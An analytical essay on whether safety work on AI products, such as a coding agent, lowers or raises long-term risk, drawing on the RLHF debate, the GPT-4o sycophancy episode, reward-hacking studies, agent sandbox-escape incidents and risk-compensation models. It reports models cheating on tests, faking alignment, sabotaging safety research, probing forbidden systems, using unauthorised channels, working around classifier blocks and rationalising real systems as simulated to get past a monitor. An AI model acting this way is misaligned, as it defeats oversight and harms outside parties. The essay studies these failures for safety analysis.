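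The AI safety company Conjecture sided with Habryka in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that markets find good ideas quickly only when many well-informed people compete to find them, and that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge, with little commercial pressure. This is a good reason to doubt that RLHF was about to appear elsewhere in 2017. The argument is weaker for coding agents today, because several large companies sell them and customers can switch between them. The coding-agent team's work on failed runs is probably much more replaceable than Christiano's early research was.

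Even so, the replacement might arrive later. Another commenter told Christiano that his work was neutral if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have, because of its effect on capabilities. Christiano rejected both halves of this argument. He said that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to get something done sooner or in a different way, and that if his work did have a harmful side effect, its size would still need to be weighed against the benefits.

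His reply also explains why replaceability can't excuse only the harm. Suppose a piece of work produces 3 units of benefit and 5 units of harm for every week by which it arrives early:

net effect = weeks gained × (benefit per week − harm per week)

If nobody else would have done the work for a year, the net effect is 52 × (3 − 5) = −104. If a competitor would have done it two weeks later, the net effect is −4. Both the harm and the benefit are 26 times smaller in the second case, so the work is still harmful on balance. An engineer who discounts the harm because a competitor would have fixed the agent anyway must apply the same discount to the benefit of saving customers' databases.

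The benefit can last longer than the harm, though, and Christiano's case for RLHF depended on this. He developed it before it had much commercial value, which gave safety researchers several years to build on it. The commercial harm could begin only when companies wanted the technique for their products, and he expected that they would have developed it themselves by then. If his work gave researchers the technique 200 weeks earlier and companies only 10 weeks earlier, it could do good overall even if each week of commercial use did several times as much harm as a week of research did good.

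Christiano also gave what he considered the best argument against this. Most of the research he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well on models as large as GPT-3, and only started to work on later ones. He had expected some of it to work on models about 100 times smaller than it needed. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on other problems until somebody else developed RLHF, so the head start was worth less than he had hoped.

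Product work seldom has such a head start, because a company usually builds a feature when customers want it. If the coding-agent team hardens its agent against prompt injection a month before a competitor would have, its customers are safer and the company has a better product for that month.

Conjecture also argues that small accelerations add up if every researcher excuses their own. If a hundred people each saved three days, they would bring powerful AI forward by 300 days. That sum assumes they don't replace one another. If any of the hundred would have made the same discovery when another declined, the group's total effect could be much larger than the sum of their separate counterfactual effects, and each person could truthfully say that their own contribution made little difference. The group's effect is more useful to estimate for an employer, or for a movement that advises many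 people about their careers.

Conjecture also argues that progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small improvement now can bring catastrophe significantly closer. This doesn't follow from exponential growth alone. If a capability doubles every year, a 5% improvement today adds a growing amount of capability over time, but it brings the dangerous level only 3.7 weeks closer, however far away that level is. To speed things up by more than that, the improvement must also raise the growth rate, for example by helping researchers make the next discovery.

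### Whether earlier progress is safer

Christiano thought holding RLHF back would do little good even if it slowed AI down for a while, because it would create an overhang. People would underestimate language models for longer, then invest in a hurry once they discovered their mistake. Capabilities would then rise more abruptly than if people had discovered it early.

He applied the same argument to the size of training runs. He would much rather the first AI that transforms society come from a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one. If budgets are still small when AI becomes dangerous, companies can increase them very quickly. If budgets normally double every year, a sudden tenfold increase packs more than three years of growth into one step and leaves governments and safety researchers much less time to react to what each new model can do.

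Christiano also believes that time is worth more later on, because researchers can study reward hacking or deception much better in a system that really does these things. He therefore expects most effective safety work to happen when AI is close to being dangerous. On this view, if RLHF moved all of AI development forward by a week, the week lost was one in 2018, when few people were doing anything about the risk. He concluded that if developers had avoided RLHF to slow AI down, faster progress later would have cancelled most of the benefit.

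Later in 2023, in a post about sharing information on language model capabilities, Christiano extended the argument to agents. He held that publishing what existing systems can and can't do reduces risk overall, even though it may attract investment. He believed this partly because agents built from language models work through steps that people can read, which he thought safer than getting the same performance from a single larger model whose reasoning is hidden. If he is right, a better coding agent could be a fairly safe way to use up an overhang, as long as its steps stay readable and reflect how it reaches its decisions.

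The argument about early and late weeks depends on the assumption that a release like ChatGPT makes later events happen sooner without shortening the time between them. Habryka doubted this. Apart from the weeks lost, he worried most that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI with both Google and Microsoft committed to it. In that case the world could also lose some of the late weeks that Christiano values most. Another commenter suggested that regulation might instead become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller rivals, and a sudden run of impressive products might alarm the public into demanding regulation.

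Conjecture equates using up an overhang with discovering new capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. A small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this technique a few years before most researchers did. Once it became widely known, companies trained models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable. Conjecture thinks the delay before the technique spread slowed AI progress considerably.

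An overhang existed during those years, and it delayed progress. Whether the delay was worth having depends on what built up in the meantime. If companies would have needed the same time to exploit the technique whenever they learned of it, the whole delay lasted. But if they had bought far more powerful computers in the meantime, the technique would have had a larger and more sudden effect when it arrived, offsetting some of the delay. ChatGPT reduced one overhang by showing people what existing models could do, but it may have enlarged another by persuading companies to buy more chips, which later discoveries can exploit.

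Conjecture also objects that nobody knows in advance which combination of model and technique will be dangerous, so every capability that people extract from a model carries some risk of catastrophe. It adds that people gain money and prestige by finding arguments for building AI, so it wants overwhelming evidence for those arguments. That incentive is a good reason to be suspicious when an AI company makes the overhang argument. But demanding overwhelming evidence from only one side settles the dispute before anyone has estimated how much of a delay would last, which neither Christiano nor Conjecture had measured.

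Nielsen worries about a different kind of overhang. Techniques such as RLHF make AI acceptable to consumers, governments and the media, and he calls this "market-supplied safety" because companies have good commercial reasons to pay for it. He argues that these companies are meanwhile building up dangerous capabilities that the public mostly can't see, and that other people can remove the safeguards or adapt the techniques for military use. He would rather people strengthen institutions and defences outside the companies, which the market does not fund.

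The replaceability argument applies here too, but with a different conclusion. If the market will supply well-behaved products anyway, whether one engineer stays on the coding-agent team or leaves hardly changes the pace of AI. Most of the effect of leaving then comes from what the engineer does instead.

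## Whether fixing today's failures makes later systems safer

The dispute over RLHF was mostly about how much time was lost because of it, measured in days or weeks. Whether the work was worth that time depends on transfer, meaning how much the fixes, methods and habits from today's products carry over to later, more capable systems.

### The transfer argument

The case for transfer has four premises:

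1. Today's products already show early forms of the failures that could make later systems dangerous.
2. Engineers who fix these failures develop methods and habits for dealing with them.
3. Those methods and habits also work on much more capable systems.
4. Without product work, they would not arrive in time.

Suppose users complain that a company's coding agent sometimes deletes a failing test instead of repairing the code. This is a mild form of reward hacking, since the agent gets a passing result without doing the job. To stop it, the company has to detect it in the agent's records, find out why training encouraged it, and check that the fix holds. A much more capable system might cheat on something more important than a test, and by then the company would have some practice at detecting and fixing this kind of behavior.

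The benefit shrinks if any premise holds only partly. Suppose a fix removes 80% of a failure in today's agent, and half of that improvement carries over to a far more capable system. If someone else would have supplied 90% of the improvement in time anyway, the team's work removes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4% of the later failure. The 0.1 applies the earlier point about replaceability to the benefit.

### Christiano's case for basic solutions first

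Christiano defended RLHF largely by arguing that the work would transfer to later systems. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He expected two serious problems. People might be unable to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct.

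He thought researchers would make more progress on such problems after building the simple version. It is hard to persuade people to work on a speculative flaw in RLHF before anyone has implemented RLHF or seen the flaw. Building it also shows which predicted failures are real. More ambitious proposals also use the same parts. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, but training still depends on learning from costly human judgements.

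Christiano also valued practical engineering skill. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismisses safety plans as too complicated to work in practice, but Christiano thinks engineers can build complicated things in small steps, with feedback at each one. He worried that safety researchers who avoided anything that made AI useful might end up doing no engineering, and then struggle to implement their own ideas.

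Christiano counted only some improvements to RLHF as progress on alignment. He favoured work on very rare but high-stakes failures, on answers that people can't easily check, and on cases where a model has information that it leaves out of its answers. If the coding agent falsely claims to have run tests, fixing that fits his list, whereas improving uptime does not.

### Failures that customers never report

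A company that wants to keep its customers will fix the failures they notice, such as a crashed run or a rude reply, but customers can't complain about failures they haven't seen. Some people therefore consider product work neutral for long-term risk, which they think comes from hidden failures, such as a model that behaves well only when watched.

Ordinary testing can miss a model that behaves well only during tests. If an agent fails at random in 0.1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 test runs is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Seeing none is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, as long as the tests resemble real use. But a model that recognised tests and misbehaved only outside them would also show no failures, however many tests were run.

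OpenAI has described one way training could produce such a model. The model's behaviour looks correct during training, but it has learned to pursue whatever it believes its grader, such as a reward model, a test or a monitor, will reward. OpenAI found that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. That does not prove they would misbehave unobserved, but a model that adapts to its grader might act differently when it thinks nobody is grading.

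Fixes could even make hidden failures harder to find by removing their symptoms. Christiano considered this objection to RLHF and replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a weak grader whose mistakes a stronger one can catch. He also doubted that leaving visible problems alone would push companies towards deeper solutions, because they would find other superficial fixes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a more specific worry, arguing that common interventions can hide misbehaviour so that it appears only when certain contexts trigger it.

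The objection is strongest if visible and hidden failures have separate causes. If the same flaw in training produces both, engineers who trace a visible failure to that flaw and fix it may also remove a hidden one.

### Self-driving cars and models that recognise tests

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, Christiano separates the technical problem of alignment from the uses companies make of it. He cares about the problem mainly because he thinks AI has a 10–20% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Companies can also use alignment techniques to make a chatbot avoid sex or politics, and he fears that people annoyed by overcautious chatbots will turn against alignment itself. He still thinks that applying the techniques to current systems helps research.

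Stephen Casper, who mainly works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), replied that he agreed about the backlash but wanted much more emphasis on near-term problems. He argued that they matter in themselves and that it is hard to imagine solving them without producing reusable tools. Safe self-driving cars need robustness, reliability and ways to handle anomalies. Good recommender systems have to infer what people truly want rather than what they seem to want. Laws on discriminatory AI could set precedents and establish procedures that later help stop riskier systems.

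Casper also thought safety researchers were making enemies of people who should be allies. One commenter saw a drawback to allying with them, since many of the engineers who build AI regard them as scolds and might listen more to safety researchers who kept their distance.

Christiano agreed with most of Casper's reply but thought it could mislead people about his own research. He was working on ways to detect when a model's output comes from an unusual internal process. For example, a model might output what a human would say instead of what is true, or detect when it is being evaluated and act differently when it detects no oversight. Neither is a pressing problem for self-driving cars, because engineers can usually find out what was on the road, and a car that hits a cyclist has probably failed to recognise her rather than chosen to hit her. People who judged his research by its value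 to car makers would therefore wonder why he didn't study the most common causes of crashes instead.

Casper answered that any misaligned model has a bug, in the sense that some inputs make it do bad things. He struggled to think of a tool that could find the insidious bugs but not the ordinary ones. A commenter suggested a method for detecting whether a model is being truthful, but Casper pointed out that the underlying technique, which compares a model's internal states on contrasting statements, had other uses. They ended up distinguishing between improving the general technique, which helps with many problems, and refining it for truthfulness, which may help only with models that have some conception of truth.

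The distinction also applies to the coding-agent team. A tool that searches millions of agent records for strange behaviour might later help find deception, while a rule that blocks one known malicious phrase probably won't. Coding agents are closer than cars to the systems Christiano worries about. He told a commenter that takeover seems most plausible when people deploy a model as an agent whose outputs become commands, and he expected coding assistants to work that way soon.

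### Flattery in GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update.

OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

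A simplified example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight w, the total reward is

w × main score + (1 − w) × user rating

| Weight on the main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (before the update) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
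| 54% (after one change) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 48% (after two changes) | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead. With both, training favours flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy specifically. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, so this one probably shared the bias that had affected training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

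OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user trials look good. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared its account to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service outage. The comparison supports the second premise, since a practice from running websites proved useful for investigating a model's behaviour.

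The case is weaker evidence that the lesson applies to much more capable systems. OpenAI could correct the mistake within days because people could see the flattery. A more capable model might earn the same ratings with flattery too subtle for people to notice, and a test for obvious sycophancy could miss it.

More direct evidence about transfer is discouraging. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* explains that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was RLHF on ordinary chats without tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it was not enough for agents. When Anthropic later tested a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, misbehaviour in agentic tests fell only slightly and levelled off early. A fix that worked for one kind of product did not carry over well to the next, let alone to a vastly more capable system.

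### Cheating in training

If cheating on coding tests makes a model worse in other ways, a visible failure and some hidden ones share a cause. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that it could pass by cheating. They also trained it on synthetic documents, which can teach a model about cheating beforehand.

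Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. They pretended to share their trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broader misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that three fixes worked. Anthropic could prevent the cheating, add more varied safety training based on human feedback, or use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. An inoculated model still cheats, but the cheating does not spread in the same way.

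In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result outside Anthropic. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. The system prompt hinted at how to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also scored worse on evaluations that gave it chances to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misalignment was much lower with inoculation prompting or with the loopholes closed.

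They also tried a more ambitious fix. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model seemed to adopt this view, defending it under hostile questioning and approving of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. The documents may have strengthened the model's association between cheating and bad behaviour, despite its stated approval of cheating.

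This is good evidence for the hidden-failure objection, at least on a small scale, because a team that had relied on questioning the model would have released the fix with confidence.

Other replications found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used openly available models. They reproduced only some of Anthropic's result and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that cheated without becoming severely misaligned. How far cheating spreads to other bad behavior therefore seems to depend on the model and the rest of its training, so it is risky to assume that a fix for one model will work on its successor.

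A later Anthropic experiment came closer to a real training run. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew a model could cheat in. An environment is a task and the software that runs and grades it. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems to find answers, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The version they started from never made unauthorised attacks.

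However, the model looked aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues also found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. It misbehaved when there was a score to gain, almost the opposite of a model that behaves well only when watched. This misbehaviour was still hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

Much of the work that prevents this kind of training is routine quality control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software around them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken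 tasks and wrong settings, and put those back only after repair. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

This case is the best support for the transfer argument because any product engineer would recognise the tasks. It also shows that it matters where the team fixes a failure. Hiding the coding agent's deleted tests from users stops the complaints, but the next model may learn the same habit. If the team instead reports the pattern to the people who train the model, and they repair the training environment that rewarded it, the next model may be better in ways customers never see.

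None of these experiments used a system much more capable than today's. It is also unclear whether the fixes last. In a separate study of automated alignment research, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks. Jose and Stastny cite another study in which the effects of early alignment training often disappeared after later training.

### Agents that reached outside systems

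In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies an unreleased research model as the main cause and blames both its training and the safeguards around it.

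The training problem was reward hacking. OpenAI later found that, during one training run that contributed to the model, agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and training had reinforced this. The test also gave agents no good way to give up. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no known solution. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other through an unauthorised channel.

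The safeguards failed for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI restrains the models in its products with instructions, automatic reviews and classifiers, but it had not applied these to this test. It also had a system that monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI calculated that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

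An internal team had also noticed forbidden internet access and communication in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. All the tests came from the same partner, and all had been connected to the internet by mistake, while the model was instructed that it had no access. Anthropic had relied mainly on the environment being set up correctly, and usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found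 the fourth incident, which dated from January, in August.

The companies' main changes correspond fairly closely to these failures:

| Company | What went wrong | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring did not cover the evaluations | It now requires monitoring of reasoning in all tool-using training and evaluations of its more capable models |
| OpenAI | Staff did not act on early signs | Clearer rules say who must respond and who can stop a run; staff should pause the activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
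| OpenAI | Agents persisted with impossible tasks | Training increasingly rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| Anthropic | One wrong setting left the internet open | It moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and asks partners to check the settings before every test |
| Anthropic | Reviews mostly came afterwards | A classifier blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person |
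| Anthropic | The instructions gave false information and no limits | Instructions must state what the model may and may not access |

Later tests showed that safeguards built for customers could have helped. In an evaluation modelled on the incident, OpenAI's model was less than a hundredth as likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic ran the classifier from its coding agent's auto mode on the records of three incidents. The classifier would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those of an internal research model.

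These results support transfer from a product to a laboratory test, but they can't establish transfer to much more capable models, which the long-term argument needs. The models in the original incidents had no reason to plan around safeguards that weren't there. In a few reruns where the classifier blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried to work around the blocks, though only in simple ways, and a stronger model might find more effective ones.

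Another monitor failed in a way that could become more serious. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the outside systems as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe.

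The incidents give mixed evidence on whether safety methods would arrive in time without product work. Many of the relevant safeguards already existed, but the companies had not used them where their models were most dangerous. Both companies made extensive changes within weeks of the failures becoming public. An engineer could have made a large difference by extending the existing monitoring to evaluations in June, but by September the company was probably about to do that anyway.

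Newer Claude models behave better in simulations. In one simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that removing environments that reward cheating from training has helped. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, eight production models never attacked the simulated company, while a model trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real incident.

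Product considerations may also have made Mythos 5 less aligned. Anthropic trained one version with environments that rewarded it for accepting defeat when a legitimate obstacle blocked a task. It trained another without them, and with a penalty for unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of the removed environments averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers removing them a mistake, and says it won't accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models.

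## How more dependable products can raise risk

Anthropic made Mythos 5 more usable but slightly less aligned. Product work could also raise long-term risk without making a system worse in any way. When a system fails less often, people use it more and trust it with riskier jobs, and its developer may feel safe building a stronger one.

### The ditch of danger

AI researcher David Krueger calls one version of this problem the "ditch of danger". In a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he argued that a company has little reason to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and the company then has a huge incentive to deploy it. The ditch is the high-risk stage between a system that nobody uses and one that is truly safe.

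Suppose an early version of the coding agent fails in 10% of runs and customers run it 100 times a day, so they can expect 10 failures a day. The team then cuts the failure rate to 1%, and customers now trust the agent with 10,000 runs a day, so they can expect 100 failures. The expected number of failures rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Here the rate fell tenfold, so the number rises if customers run the agent more than 1,000 times a day.

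Customers may still be right to prefer the better agent. Successful runs rose from 90 to 9,900, which justifies the additional failures if each takes an hour to repair. But extra successes can't make up for a failure that nobody can reverse. The calculation also counts all failures as equally bad, although customers who trust the agent may move it from test projects to production databases, where each failure does more damage.

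Krueger's argument also depends on who bears the risk. He imagines making a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but a seller who values his own life at $10 million would count the risk to himself as a $10 loss. One such system would probably do no harm, but if 700,000 developers each took the same independent risk, the chance of catastrophe would be about 50%. Krueger says he wouldn't deploy the system himself, but he expects that if such systems exist, everyone will probably die very quickly.

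The best reply is that the danger comes from stopping halfway, and that more product work can bring the risk back down. If the team cuts the failure rate to 0.01% and use grows to 100,000 runs, expected failures fall back to 10. If use then stops growing, a rate of 0.001% brings them down to 1. This reply is reasonable for failures people can see and recover from. It is less reassuring if one failure along the way could be permanent, or if the company keeps replacing the agent with a more powerful model that has new ways to fail. Krueger also thinks that finding out whether a system is safe is a large part of the work of making it safe, so a company might wrongly believe the risk had come back down.

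The argument also assumes that better engineering causes the extra use. If customers would otherwise have made the same 10,000 runs with a competitor's agent that fails 2% of the time, the team's agent prevents 100 failures. The ditch is therefore a bigger worry for work that makes a new use of AI practical than for work that improves one of several similar products.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

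Undependable behaviour can keep a model from being released, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and add it to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. In some internal tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. OpenAI announced in late September that it had shelved the release.

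Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and showed less "laziness", but that it sometimes used outside tools and services when doing so could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model working on hard tasks and making it respect its limits.

If engineers had fixed the honesty and scope problems in time, OpenAI would probably have released a more capable agent to work with less supervision. Customers would have got a safer model than the one OpenAI withheld, provided the fix worked everywhere. But a fix that worked only in OpenAI's tests would have removed the obstacle to release and left the danger in place. The ditch argument is mainly about fixes that work only in tests.

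The case is weaker evidence that undependable products slow AI development as a whole, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra, launched only weeks earlier. OpenAI had also already trained GPT-6.1 Astra and hoped to reuse its base for later GPT-6 models. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that the company gave no new release date when it confirmed the decision.

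### Risk compensation

Customers respond to a safer product by using it more, and developers may respond by building something riskier. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Peltzman's finding that drivers largely offset safety improvements by driving more dangerously.

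The effect seems to be larger when people gain more from taking extra risk. The post cites later studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, as especially strong evidence of a large effect. Going slightly faster may win a driver the race, whereas on an ordinary trip it only means arriving a little earlier. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* says that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of measures such as seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it.

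*Notes on risk compensation* gives a simple model of one AI developer. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. It tries to maximise

(C + k) × chance of survival

Here k is how strongly the developer prefers life without the AI to a catastrophe. One formula for the chance of survival that fits the post's assumptions is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability (C) and rises with safety work (S). The developer's best choice is then C = S − k, or no AI if S is less than k. The table uses k = 1.

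| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 3 | 97% |

The percentages are not forecasts, but they show how the result depends on whether useful capability has a limit. Without a limit, each safety improvement leads the developer to push capability so much further that survival becomes less likely. With a limit, the chance of survival falls at first and then recovers. The post suggests that the second pattern is typical and gives aeroplanes as an example. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because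 passengers gain almost nothing from reckless flying.

The developer responds to how safe it thinks the system is. Suppose the true amount of safety work is 4 but the developer believes it is 8. It then chooses a capability of 7 and expects a 42% chance of survival, when the real chance is 17%. A reader commenting on *Notes on risk compensation* therefore suggested telling people when a safety measure has achieved less than they believe. The post's author thinks misperception can increase risk compensation, reduce it or leave it unchanged, and does not claim to know how large the effect is in AI.

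### Safety improvements in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to take more risk. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) examines whether safety breakthroughs always make AI systems safer when companies compete. In its model, a company can get a more capable system by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough lets every company reach its current performance more safely. But each can also use the breakthrough to reach higher performance at the old level of risk, and a company that forgoes this gain may lose to a competitor that takes it.

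In a simplified version, risk is proportional to performance divided by the quality of safety technology, so it rises when performance grows by a larger proportion than safety technology does. If the technology becomes twice as good and performance stays the same, risk halves. If companies respond by doubling performance, risk returns to where it started, and if they more than double it, risk ends up higher than before.

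How much performance grows depends on how much room companies have to increase it. Modeling Cooperation describes a "performance boundary", beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. A safety improvement reduces risk when companies are already at this boundary, because they can't use it to increase performance further. If they were holding back because of the danger, they still have room to increase performance, so a small safety improvement may not reduce risk at all. A large enough improvement takes them to the boundary, after which total safety rises.

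Oddly, this implies that safety improvements may help most when companies are careless, because careless companies have already pushed performance as far as they can. In the model, a safety improvement can also raise total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and the winner of the race depends on performance in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. More plausibly, competition cancels some or all of the improvement's benefit.

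Anthropic's auto mode looks like a case of partial compensation, because customers used the safer agent to get more done. If flagged sessions were equally common in both modes and activity rose by 25%, the lower rate of serious harm would still have cut total serious harm by about half. This is encouraging for customers' data, but it doesn't show whether confidence in the safeguard led Anthropic to build more powerful models sooner.

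Lower risk might also make a race last longer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever only if that risk is low. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

A company's position in the AI race could affect how carefully it develops AI more than the level of danger does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race with three levels of risk. If falling behind also drives real companies to develop unsafely, as the title suggests it did in the experiment, a better product could make rivals less careful even if its seller becomes no more reckless.

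Product work that makes computing cheaper raises a similar problem. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models what happens when the things developers need, such as computing power, get cheaper. The effect on safety depends on whether extra compute improves safety or performance faster. Helping a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often makes everyone safer, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful can do harm. Engineers who join a company because they consider it the most responsible one therefore also need to ask how much more responsible it is.

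The best reply to the risk compensation argument is that a more successful developer may choose to spend more on safety. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that if extra capability becomes less valuable to a company as it gets ahead, the company will use some of its advantage to reduce risk. Redwood adds that this effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to competitors through products, hiring, conversations and hacking. The reply is therefore more convincing for a company with a secure lead than for one whose customers can quickly switch to a competitor.

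### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that safety work can be harmful even without competition, which they call "a climb to Armageddon". They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher before she falls, so she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

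Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. In the AI case, they define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

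Cappelen and colleagues do not apply this argument to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later. Protecting the coding agent against hijacking is more like giving the climber chalk, because it lets the company trust the agent with more. Withholding the production password is more like limiting how high the climber can go.

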